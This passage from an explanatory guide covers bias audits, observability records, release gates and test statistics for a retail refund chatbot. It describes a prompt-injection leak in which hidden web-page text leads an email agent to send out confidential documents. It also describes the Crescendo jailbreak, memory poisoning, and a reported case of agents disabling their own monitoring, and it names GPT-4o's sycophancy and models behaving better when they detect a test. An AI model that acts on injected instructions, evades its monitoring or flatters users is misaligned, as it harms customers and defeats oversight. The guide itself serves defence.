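| Demeaning answer | One confirmed case | Employee on duty | Apologise; look for similar answers |

The first threshold is strict because the test runs every night. At the usual 5% level, the test would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. At one in 1,000, it would raise about one every three years. The McNemar test statistic must then exceed 10.83, which it would if 20 pairs favoured one name and three favoured the other. Detecting a smaller gap would require combining results from several nights, with fresh requests each night.

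Fixing the chatbot doesn't compensate customers it has already refused, so the owner should also find the last test that showed no gap and have staff recheck refusals made since then. They can do this only if the retailer has kept suitable records.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, which makes it a useful test of whether mandatory audits work. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may not use such a tool unless they ensure that a bias audit has been done and give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity.

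The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool. For tools that score applicants, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as selected. This would be a poor test of the retailer's ranking tool, because two groups could be equally common among the top 150 of 300 applicants while one was almost absent from the 20 the manager considers.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and had found 116 by early November 2024. The audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The low number doesn't prove that employers broke the law, because not all such software makes decisions and employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool. An employer could argue, for example,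 that the manager who reads the top 20 applications makes the decision. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023.

The published audits were often uninformative. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, calculated as in the survey example, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share was 28%. Some audits pooled data from several employers, so readers could not tell how the tool had treated one company's applicants. At least one used randomly generated scores, so readers could learn nothing about the tool from it.

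Enforcement was also weak, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek penalties of up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day. But according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), the new mayor's first orders to the agency, in January 2026, concerned hidden fees and subscription traps.

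On this evidence, a duty to publish figures achieves little when companies decide whether it applies to them and regulators rarely check. It did give outside researchers some figures to examine. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public archive, a standard format and the version number of each tool, which would make missing or recycled audits much easier to spot.

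The federal government is moving away from such measurements. In a June 9, 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for its review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the workforce reports from which New York takes its race and sex categories.

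Employers still have reason to measure bias. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for neutral-looking rules that disproportionately harm a protected group will outlast the guidelines. Private lawsuits also continue. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large US companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

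## What must be recorded when a model runs

Staff can recheck refused refunds only if the retailer has kept records of them. Records matter more for a chatbot than for ordinary software, where an engineer can often reproduce a fault by entering the same input again. If a chatbot quotes the wrong return period in one answer out of 50, an engineer who repeats the customer's question will probably get a correct answer and learn nothing about the error.

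Observability is the ability to work out from a system's records what it is doing and why. Engineers usually keep three kinds of record, called signals. A log lists events, such as logins, with the time of each. A metric is a number that a program measures repeatedly, such as requests per minute. A trace records, in order, the steps the system took to handle one request.

### A data leak that looks like normal service

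Microsoft guidance from March 2026 gives the example of an email agent that delegates web searches to a second agent. The second agent reads a page containing hidden instructions, and the email agent receives them as if they came from a trusted source. It follows them and sends confidential documents to people who should not have them.

Traditional monitoring would miss the leak because every step succeeded. The page loaded, both models answered, and the mail server accepted the message. If the email agent handles 10,000 requests a day, takes about four seconds on each, and fails on 50, the leak is one more four-second request that didn't fail, so even a very strict alarm on response times or error rates would not go off.

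To detect a leak or reconstruct it later, an investigator needs to know what text each agent read, where that text came from and what the agent did next.

### What each signal has to add

Microsoft keeps the usual signals but records more in each. It adds evaluation scores and evidence of whether the system followed the company's policies.

| Record | Ordinary software | Added for an AI system | Evidence of the email leak |
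| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | Time, user, errors | Prompts and answers; tool calls; sources of retrieved text; permissions in effect | The hidden instructions and the page they came from |
| Metrics | Response time, errors, number of requests | Tokens, agent turns, amount of text retrieved | Probably none, for a single email |
| Traces | Steps of one request | Steps across a whole conversation and between agents | The path from the web page to the email |
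| Evaluation scores | None | Quality of answers; whether sources support them; correct use of tools | Perhaps a low score for an action nobody requested |
| Policy decisions | Allowed and refused logins | What each filter, limit and approval step decided | Whether any control checked the recipients |

The log should record the permissions the system used during the run, because someone may change the settings before an investigation begins. Suppose a refund chatbot shows Anna a stranger's order. If the lookup ran with Anna's permissions, the fault is in the database. If it ran through a service account, the database worked as intended and the fault is in the chatbot's design.

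Traces have to cover whole conversations because some attacks develop over many messages. Microsoft cites Crescendo, a jailbreak in which each message looks harmless until the conversation reaches forbidden content. If every message in a conversation has the same conversation identifier, a reviewer can read them in order.

Microsoft recommends linking records for as long as the system's memory lasts. If an assistant saves a malicious instruction to its memory in March and acts on it in June, an investigator who has only the June conversation will find the instruction but not where it came from. Each remembered item should therefore carry the identifier of the conversation that created it.

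### The trace of one refund

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for logs, metrics and traces, so that tools from different companies can read them. Its conventions for generative AI specify names for each step and each piece of information about it. A trace consists of spans, each recording the name, start and end of one step. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a typical arrangement, with one span for the agent's whole task and a span inside it for each inference and tool call.

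The trace for the customer with the broken 32-euro kettle might look like this. The span names and fields follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and the values are invented.

| Span | Seconds | Recorded without message content | Recorded only if the retailer opts in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `invoke_agent refund-assistant` | 6.0 | Conversation identifier; agent version | System prompt; customer's message; final answer |
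| `retrieval help-pages` | 0.2 | Data source | Search text; identifiers of the pages found |
| `chat model-a` | 1.6 | Model requested; model used; 3,000 input tokens | Full context; request for the order |
| `execute_tool find_order` | 0.1 | Tool name; call identifier | Order number; order details |
| `chat model-a` | 1.7 | 3,500 input tokens | Full context; request for the refund |
| `execute_tool pay_refund` | 0.4 | Tool name; call identifier | Order number; 32 euros; payment result |
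| `chat model-a` | 1.9 | 4,000 input tokens | Full context; message to the customer |

By default, the trace would record that the chatbot called the refund tool, but not the amount or the order. Someone investigating the split refund on the 90-euro coffee machine would see two calls to `pay_refund` but couldn't tell whether both payments were for the same item. The retailer should record at least the order number and the amount for every call.

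Engineers would have to record the permissions in effect and whether the refund cap allowed the payment themselves, because the standard fields for a tool call don't include either. The retailer's code manages the conversation history, so it may also have to supply the conversation identifier. The agent version field is a convenient place to record which system prompt was in use.

Recording both the model requested and the model that answered can reveal when the supplier changes the model. The retailer may request a model by a general name and get a response from a dated version, so a new date in the recorded version name would show that the version has changed. These records won't reveal a change made under the same version name.

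OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also defines a standard record for an evaluation score, which an engineer can attach to the answer it describes. The record can include a readable label, because a score of 1 may mean "relevant" in one scoring system and "not relevant" in another. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry only carries these scores, and the company still has to do the evaluation.

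### How settled the conventions are

The conventions are usable but unfinished. Wang reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had not officially released anything from it by August 21. On December 4, Holloran (2026) wrote in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the repository was still marked "Development", which means that names can change. For example, the name of one cached-token count included `cache_creation` in the April specification but `cache_write` in Holloran's December code.

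A renamed field can disable an alert without anyone noticing. If the alert adds up the values under the old name, the total will be zero and the alert won't sound. OpenTelemetry reduces this risk by telling the makers of recording tools not to switch existing users to new names by default. As a result, two of a company's components may use different names for the same thing. The retailer should pin the version of each recording tool and, after any upgrade, send a known request and check that every expected field appears.

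Products also need recording code, which common names do not provide. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes adding this code as substantial engineering work for each new framework, and the project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of it under engineers' review. Suppliers are also taking on some of the work. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform in October, in public beta. But a supplier's records cannot cover the retailer's refund caps and payment code, because these run on the retailer's own servers.

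### Staging an incident before release

Microsoft argues that observability should be a release requirement. It says a system "may not be ready for production" if the company can't reconstruct an agent's run from its logs and traces, or can't detect when untrusted text enters trusted input.

The best argument for this position is that a company can fix a weak filter after an incident, but it can never find out what the model read if it didn't record it at the time. Microsoft's guidance contains no data on whether better records shorten investigations or reduce harm, and Microsoft sells several of the monitoring products it recommends. The requirement would be excessive for the help-page search, but it is reasonable for the refund chatbot, which pays out money and reads private orders.

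The requirement needs a test, because a system can produce many records that don't help an investigator. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* suggests tracking the share of a company's AI systems that send logs and traces to monitoring tools, but a system with useless logs would count towards that share. It also suggests tracking the share of likely attacks that the records cover. This is more useful, but someone still has to establish that the records are good enough.

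The retailer can find out by staging an incident on the isolated copy of the chatbot. One tester writes a delivery note containing an instruction to refund a different order, then runs the attack among several hundred ordinary conversations. An employee who did not build the system gets only what a real complaint would contain, such as "A customer received a refund for something she didn't return, on Tuesday afternoon." The employee has two hours to answer five questions from the records alone.

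| Question | Record that would answer it | How the record could fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the chatbot do? | Tool calls with order numbers and amounts | It has only the tool's name |
| What text led to it? | Full context, with the source of each part | It identifies a help page that someone has since edited |
| Which version was running? | Model used; versions of the system prompt and tools | It has only the model the retailer requested |
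| What did the controls decide? | Permission used; result of every cap and filter | It covers refusals but not approvals |
| Whom else did it affect? | Every conversation that included the same text | The system kept only a sample |

The system fails the test if the employee has to ask an engineer what happened, because the engineer might be on holiday during a real incident. The tester should also note whether any alert sounded and how long after the attack it did.

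A harder version of the test includes innocent errors. Microsoft wants records that reviewers can use to tell a model's mistake from an attack through untrusted text, since the two can have identical results. The tester could stage six wrong refunds, some caused by a planted instruction and others by an order for two similar kettles, and ask the employee to identify the cause of each. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right.

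Records of the context show what the model read, but don't prove which part caused its action. Wang notes that the traces don't expose the model's private reasoning either. To test for the cause, an investigator can rerun the recorded context many times on the test copy, with and without the suspicious text. If the chatbot requests the wrong refund in 31 of 50 runs with the delivery note and in none of the 50 without it, the note was almost certainly the cause. These reruns require the full text of the context, and the supplier must still offer the same model version.

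A staged incident is also unusually recent. A real complaint may arrive two months after the incident, when the retailer has deleted some of the records. The retailer should repeat the exercise with only the records that would remain by then.

### Baselines and drift

People can reconstruct an incident only after they know that something went wrong. To find problems sooner, Microsoft recommends recording an agent's normal activity, called a behavioural baseline, and setting alerts for meaningful departures from it. The baseline can include how often the agent calls each tool, how much text it retrieves, how many tokens it uses, and how its evaluation scores vary.

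Microsoft doesn't specify a period for the comparison, and the right one depends on the problem. The retailer's chatbot gets 2,000 refund requests a month and approves about 80% of them, or about 53 a day. That is a little over two an hour, so an hour with six or more refunds would occur by chance about once every 40 hours. An alert set at six an hour would soon annoy the staff with false alarms, but a burst of 20 false refunds in an hour would be easy to see.

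A slower fraudster would be harder to spot. Five false refunds a day would add 35 to a normal weekly total of about 373, which is within ordinary variation (the standard deviation, a measure of typical random variation, is about 19). Over four weeks they would add 140 to about 1,493. An increase that large, more than three and a half standard deviations (about 39 each), would rarely happen by chance. Real sales vary more than this calculation assumes, so the retailer might need even longer. It should use both a short and a long window, and compare each hour with the same hour on the same weekday in earlier weeks, since customers don't shop evenly through the week.

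If the baseline consists only of the most recent weeks, a slow fraud becomes part of what counts as normal for the alert. The retailer can avoid this by also keeping a fixed baseline from a month whose refunds staff have checked.

Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour or inputs that isn't caused by an attack, but it can set off the same alerts as one. A new model may send fewer doubtful cases to staff, which raises the number of refunds just as fraud would. It may also look up each order twice and write longer answers, which can look like someone searching through orders. Drift can also come from customers. If one batch of kettles has a faulty switch, genuine refunds will jump. If the shop opens in Poland, message length and token use may change overnight.

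The nightly set of identical test requests helps separate these causes, because customers can't change it.

| Cause | Nightly tests | Live conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud by customers | No change | Change mostly in a few accounts or wordings |
| Model update | Change | Change for all customers from the same moment |
| New customers or a faulty product | No change | Change mostly in one language, country or product |

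The pattern is only a guide, because a fraudster with 500 accounts may resemble a new group of customers, and a malicious comment on a help page can alter the nightly results if the tests search the live pages. An attack might also begin on the day of a model update, so staff should read some of the unusual traces before they accept the new figures as normal. Before a planned model change, the retailer can get a provisional baseline by running a week's recorded requests through the new model on the test copy.

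Suppliers count input tokens differently, so switching supplier can make usage appear to change when it has not. Suppliers often store text they have recently processed and charge less when a customer sends it again. Holloran notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes this cached text, while Anthropic's lists it separately. If 3,000 of 3,500 input tokens come from the cache, a retailer that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and copied only the main input count would record a drop from 3,500 to 500. An attacker could then use several times the normal amount before reaching the old alert level. OpenTelemetry's conventions call for the full total, so the retailer's code should add the cached and uncached counts before storing them.

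Baselines are also poor at catching a single serious act. The leak in Microsoft's example might have added one email to thousands, and no sensible baseline alert would trigger on so small a change. A fixed rule would work better, such as an alert whenever an agent reads a web page and then sends a document to an address the company has never used.

### The case against recording everything

A copy of every prompt and answer would help an investigator, but customers have good reason to object. People tell a support chatbot where they live, when they will be away and sometimes why they are ill. Employees paste in passwords. Tool results add the contents of orders, so the log gradually becomes a second customer database, and anyone who can read it can bypass the permission checks on the original. Holloran warns that a company's tracing supplier probably has looser access controls than the company's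 own database.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a log database open to the internet without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it in January 2025, within minutes of examining DeepSeek's public websites. It contained over a million log entries dating from January 6, including chat histories and API keys in plain text. One column held the names of spans, so the exposed records included traces. Wiz announced the finding on January 29 (Crouse 2025, *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*).

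Visitors could also control the database, so an intruder might have altered or deleted the evidence of a break-in. Wiz only listed what was there, and DeepSeek promptly closed the access after Wiz reported it. Wiz sells cloud security and has an interest in publicising such cases, but the fault was as basic as the password 123456 at McHire, and exploiting it did not require attacking a model. If DeepSeek had never stored the chats in its logs, the open database would have exposed far less.

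OpenTelemetry recommends that recording tools leave out instructions, messages and answers unless a developer opts in, citing storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules. The retailer's reason for recording less is privacy. Storage cost hardly matters in its case, because a thousand conversations a day at 20,000 tokens each come to about 80 megabytes of text, or under 30 gigabytes a year.

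### What each safeguard costs an investigator

A company can reduce the danger in four main ways, each of which makes some investigations harder.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What an investigator loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redaction | Names, addresses, passwords and card numbers | Details that may be the evidence |
| Sampling | Everyone whose conversation the company did not keep | Most rare incidents, and the number of people affected |
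| Short retention | Older conversations | Incidents that people report late |
| Restricted access | All conversations, from most employees | Time, especially at night |

Redaction replaces sensitive details before the system stores the text. If the chatbot shows Anna a stranger's address, the redacted log may contain only "[address]", and the investigator can't tell whether it was her own. The retailer can solve this by giving each address its own label, so that Anna's is always "address 17" and the stranger's is always "address 42". Software can replace addresses it knows from order records, but it will miss some that customers type differently and won't recognise every remark about an illness. The retailer should delete passwords and API keys, because investigators don't need them.

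Sampling is a poor choice for security. If the retailer keeps one conversation in ten and an attack affects three, the chance that it has kept any of them is only 27%. Many systems also decide when a trace starts whether to keep it, before anyone knows whether it will include a refund. The retailer could keep every conversation that involves a payment, a private order or a filter alarm, and sample the rest, such as questions about delivery times. The system would then have to hold each trace until the conversation ends, and sampling the rest would still lose some conversations in which a malicious help page misled a customer.

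Short retention does more harm when problems take longer to discover. Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in May. A company that deleted its records after 30 days could not have checked whether anyone had used the flaw during most of that period, so a finding of "no evidence" would have meant little. A good compromise is to delete the full text after 30 days but keep order numbers, amounts, versions and policy decisions for a year. An investigator could then count suspicious refunds from six months ago, but not read what the customers wrote. When an incident begins, staff should be able to stop the deletion of potentially relevant records.

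Restricting who can read the recorded text preserves the most evidence. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer investigating slow answers can then see the timings without reading anyone's messages. The two or three employees who may open the text should have to give a reason, and the system should record each access. The employee on duty also needs emergency access that alerts a manager, or a weekend leak may continue until Monday. These rules help only if the separate store enforces them, and DeepSeek's database did not.

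For the refund chatbot, the retailer could combine restricted access, consistent codes and deletion of the full text after 30 days. It should record every conversation that involves orders or payments, rather than a sample. Microsoft recommends settling such choices in a data contract, a written agreement on what to capture and how long to keep it. Lawyers, security staff and the system's engineers should agree on the contract before launch. The reconstruction exercise should use exactly the records the contract allows.

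Access rules must also cover the agent, because it may interfere with its own monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Separate code should write the records through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them, and the agent should have no access to that account or to the monitoring settings. The retailer can check for missing entries by comparing each day's refund records with the payment company's list of refunds.

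## Turning test results into a release decision

By launch week, the official who approves the refund chatbot has several kinds of evidence: a passed access check, a count of successful attacks, an accuracy figure for each language, the outcome of a staged incident and perhaps a tester's note raising concerns. Averaging them could let a good result offset a dangerous one. The retailer should instead decide, before anyone sees the results, how each one can affect the release.

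### Hard gates, waivers and reported measures

A hard gate is a requirement that must be met for release, regardless of the other results. Missing a waivable threshold also blocks release unless a named person accepts the miss in writing. A reported measure does not block release by itself, but the official weighs it with everything else.

| Kind | Example for the chatbot | If the result is bad | If the result is missing |
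| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard gate | One account cannot read another's orders | No release | No release |
| Waivable threshold | At least 95% correct answers in each language | Delay, or a signed waiver | Delay |
| Reported measure | Cost per conversation | The official considers it | The official notes the gap |

A requirement works well as a hard gate if failing it would do serious harm and its test seldom fails a sound release. The account check meets both conditions, since it tests ordinary code. Tests of the model's varying answers raise more false alarms, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of tests. If a release had to pass 20 independent tests that each wrongly failed a sound release 5% of the time, 64% of sound releases would fail at least one. Engineers would soon get used to rerunning failed tests until they passed.

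A waiver should state the test result, the reason for accepting it, any temporary protection and an expiry date, because a waiver that never expires permanently lowers the release threshold.

GitLab's *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features* base the amount of evidence required on a feature's risk and the team's confidence in its output. If risk and confidence are both high, the feature needs at least 500 test cases on the identified risks, several sessions with at least ten outside users each, and leadership's explicit approval before general availability. If risk is high and confidence is low, the team should not proceed until confidence improves. If both are unknown, the team should not release the feature. This last rule keeps a team that has done no testing from treating the absence of known problems as grounds for release.

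Delaying a release makes sense when a fix or more evidence could change the decision. Refusing makes sense for uses the company would reject even if every test passed, such as turning down job applicants with no way to appeal.

### What a clean test proves

For the worst failures, testers hope to see none, so the official needs to know what zero failures means. If the chatbot fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the clean result leaves plausible:

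*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million conversations at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that detecting no events doesn't show that a treatment causes none.

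A system that passes all 300 test cases could still fail ten times a day if it handles 1,000 conversations a day. The retailer might tolerate ten wrong return periods a day, but not ten leaked addresses. No practical number of test conversations could show that leaks are acceptably unlikely, which is another reason to prevent them in code.

Small risks also accumulate when an agent acts often. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that an agent with a 0.5% chance of failure per action has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions.

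Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean tests are good evidence about common failures and poor evidence about rare ones. If a system fails 1% of the time, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 test cases without a failure. But a clean result on 520 prompts would do little to support a developer's claim that an update halved the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, because the set would come back clean 59% of the time at the old rate and 77% at the new one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty with 2,000 runs per model, which typically show no failures before or after further training.

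### Why chosen cases weaken the inference

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble real use. Hand-written cases often meet neither condition. If 60 cases consist of ten rewordings of each of six situations, they may provide little more evidence than six cases, and six cases with no failures leave an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate.

Failures also cluster in certain kinds of input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found systematic patterns in the mistakes that three models made on mathematical word problems. The retailer's chatbot might fail only when an order contains two similar items. If such orders make up 2% of requests and the chatbot gets half of them wrong, its overall failure rate is 1%. A random sample of 300 real requests would include about six of these orders, but a tester who never thought of them could write 3,000 test cases and see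 no failures.

NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running each case several times makes the estimate of accuracy on the test more precise, but it can't show how a chatbot handles situations that aren't in the test. Repetition is still useful for finding inconsistent answers. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, calls for three to five trials of each scenario before release. It also requires teams to report the results for each scenario, since an average could hide one that always fails.

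Deliberately difficult cases can mislead in the other direction. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an updated GPT-5 gave compliant answers in 92% of hard mental health test conversations, up from 27%. Non-compliant answers fell by 89% on the test, while OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in recent real traffic. The company had picked the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

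One remedy is to test on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last answer from recent chats and having the new model write a replacement. Across several GPT-5 releases, the predicted rates of undesirable behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were far larger. The method also makes it harder for a model to detect a test and behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated chats and 5.4% of real traffic as tests, compared with nearly all the cases in some conventional test sets.

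OpenAI doesn't expect this approach to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Users may also ask a new product different things from what they asked in old chats. The retailer has no chatbot traffic before launch, but it has requests that customers sent to its support staff.

### A readiness score for AI applications

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, March 2026) describes software that runs tests, combines the results into a score and can block a release. The score covers six measures: workflow success, policy compliance, faithfulness (whether the retrieved text supports the answer), retrieval of the right documents, cost and response time. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the weights depend on the company's priorities.

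| Measure | Weight with cost first | Weight with risk first | Weight with speed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workflow success | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Policy compliance | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Retrieval | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Response time | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The main experiment tested every combination of two question sets, three priorities, three retrieval depths, three random samples and three models, giving 162 test cells. Each cell used 60 questions about either scientific claims or finance. On the finance questions, with speed as the top priority and five retrieved documents, the small model GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.808 and the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 0.710. GPT-5.2 was slower and scored much lower on faithfulness. Maiorano suspects that GPT-5.2 paraphrased its sources more freely and that the automatic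 measure penalised this, so measurement error may explain part of the gap.

None of the 162 cells measured policy compliance, so they provide no evidence that the harness blocks unsafe releases. That evidence comes from a separate task in which GPT-4.1 sorted customer-support and IT tickets into queues. Maiorano deliberately damaged the prompt and ran 60 cases for each version. Removing key safety constraints lowered policy compliance by 0.97 on the customer-support tickets and 0.93 on the IT tickets, to zero on both. A different change, meant to bias the routing, lowered compliance by 0.08 and 0.02, respectively. The harness rejected all four versions.

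The customer-support prompt without safety constraints was faster than the original and routed more tickets to the right queue. A team that looked only at speed and accuracy could have taken it for an improvement.

These results show that the harness can detect a fault when someone has removed the rules it checks. They are much weaker evidence that it can detect unknown faults. Maiorano didn't test harmless changes, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The smallest drop that led to a rejection, 0.02, amounts to about one case in 60, which could easily be chance.

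The same study includes a more realistic example, in which nobody planted the fault. An ordinary prompt revision, intended as an improvement, reduced average policy compliance on the customer-support tickets from 0.97 to 0.89. Maiorano discusses the revision mainly in terms of speed and routing accuracy and reports no gate decision on it. Detecting such a drop protects users only if someone uses the result to decide whether to release the change.

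A release that is no worse than its predecessor may still not be good enough to use, so the retailer needs fixed minimum standards as well as a comparison with the previous version. For example, GPT-4.1 put about 29% of customer-support tickets in the right queue, while a much simpler word-counting program got 50% right.

### How a missing result can raise the score

The harness calculates its score from whichever measures are present. It multiplies each result by its weight, adds the products and divides by the total weight of those measures. Take the risk-first weights, with policy compliance at 0.6, faithfulness at 0.8 and the other four measures at 0.9:

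0.25 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.805

If the policy test crashes and returns nothing, the calculation becomes:

(0.20 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.9) ÷ 0.75 = 0.873

The chatbot hasn't changed, but its score has risen by almost 0.07. With a pass mark of 0.85, the missing test would turn a rejection into an approval. The score rises whenever the missing result would have been below the average of the others, so a team under pressure has an incentive to leave its worst test broken.

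Maiorano chose this formula because some measures don't apply to some tasks. The harness lists missing measures beside the score. Results can also go missing by accident. This happened in the study, where the answer relevance measure came back empty in every run and Maiorano left it out of the scores.

Policy compliance is a hard gate in the harness because a weighted average lets good results compensate for violations. A chatbot with zero for policy and perfect marks everywhere else would still score 0.75. But a hard gate can still let a release through when the result is missing. If the code blocks a release only when the result is below a limit, a missing result won't block it in many programming languages, because comparing a missing number with a limit yields "false".

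The retailer's code should therefore start from a list of required results and block release if any is missing, out of date or from a different version of the chatbot. If a measure doesn't apply, someone should record why before the tests run. Engineers can check the rule by deleting a required result and confirming that the code blocks the release.

### Promote, hold or roll back

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) applied a similar idea for four weeks to a marketing assistant made of eight cooperating agents, which was still in internal testing. Its developers evaluated it 38 times over more than 20 internal releases, while their question bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios.

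The gate had five thresholds: 80% task success, 90% preservation of context in research conversations, 95% on safety tests, 80% of answers citing evidence where they should, and a response time under 15 seconds for 95% of requests. A version that met all five got PROMOTE. A version that fell below 70% of any target (for evidence, below 56%) got ROLLBACK. Any other version got HOLD, and engineers examined it by hand.

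Of the 38 runs, 36 ended in PROMOTE and two in ROLLBACK. Both rollbacks came at the start, when only 50% of the relevant answers cited evidence. Without the evidence threshold, the gate would have promoted both versions. Removing the safety threshold would not have changed any decision.

The study shows that a team can run such a gate routinely, at a median of about seven minutes per run. The study is weak evidence that the gate's decisions are good. The gate never returned HOLD, and the two versions it rejected count as severe failures only by its own measure. No outside customers used the product, so there was no record of harm to compare with the decisions.

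The retailer should also review its thresholds. A version that failed 30% of its safety tests would get HOLD, not ROLLBACK. In 18 runs with the banks of 59 and 86 questions, the safety rate was exactly 97.0% every time, which suggests that the same safety failure recurred from version to version. Each run cleared the 95% threshold, so nobody had to sign a waiver. A person should read every safety failure, even when the overall rate clears the threshold.

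### Errors of judges and tuning to the test

Maiorano also had two people and a language model judge 60 answers without seeing the gate's decisions. The language model rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had accepted, for reasons such as invented product features, truncated text or the wrong language. It accepted 13 of the 20 that the gate had rejected. The gate had rejected most of those 13 because they were slow or had taken the wrong route through the agents, which a reader can't see from the text.

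The two people agreed on 83% of the answers, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.36, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One of them agreed with the gate no better than chance. Human judgement is an imperfect standard even among specialists. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's mental health answers for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time.

Model judges are nevertheless common in release testing, and OpenAI uses them to score its baseline safety tests. If a judge detects only 70% of bad answers, 300 cases with no reported failures leave an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.4% instead of 1%. The retailer can estimate the judge's detection rate by mixing known bad answers into the ones it scores.

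A team can also tune its product to a fixed set of questions, even without cheating. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a chatbot on 60 cases each, and every version fails 5% of the time. Each version has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 cases. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one version will do so, even though none is better than the others.

Maiorano argues that the marketing assistant's developers weren't tuning it to the test questions, because its success rate declined slightly as the question bank grew. The decline is reasonable evidence against extreme tuning. But the developers wrote the questions themselves, and if the new ones were harder, the success rate could have fallen even if the assistant had been tuned to the old ones.

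The usual remedy is to keep some cases away from the developers. *READY or Not* (2026) sets its thresholds on one group of cases and freezes them before running 375 others. NIST is doing something similar on a larger scale with a programme that evaluates models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Past failures need a separate set of test cases. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires permanently adding a case for each incident and forbids dropping a failing case to get a release through. These cases show whether an old fault has returned. Passing them is weak evidence of how often the chatbot will fail on new cases, because engineers have already fixed it for exactly the old ones.

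### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

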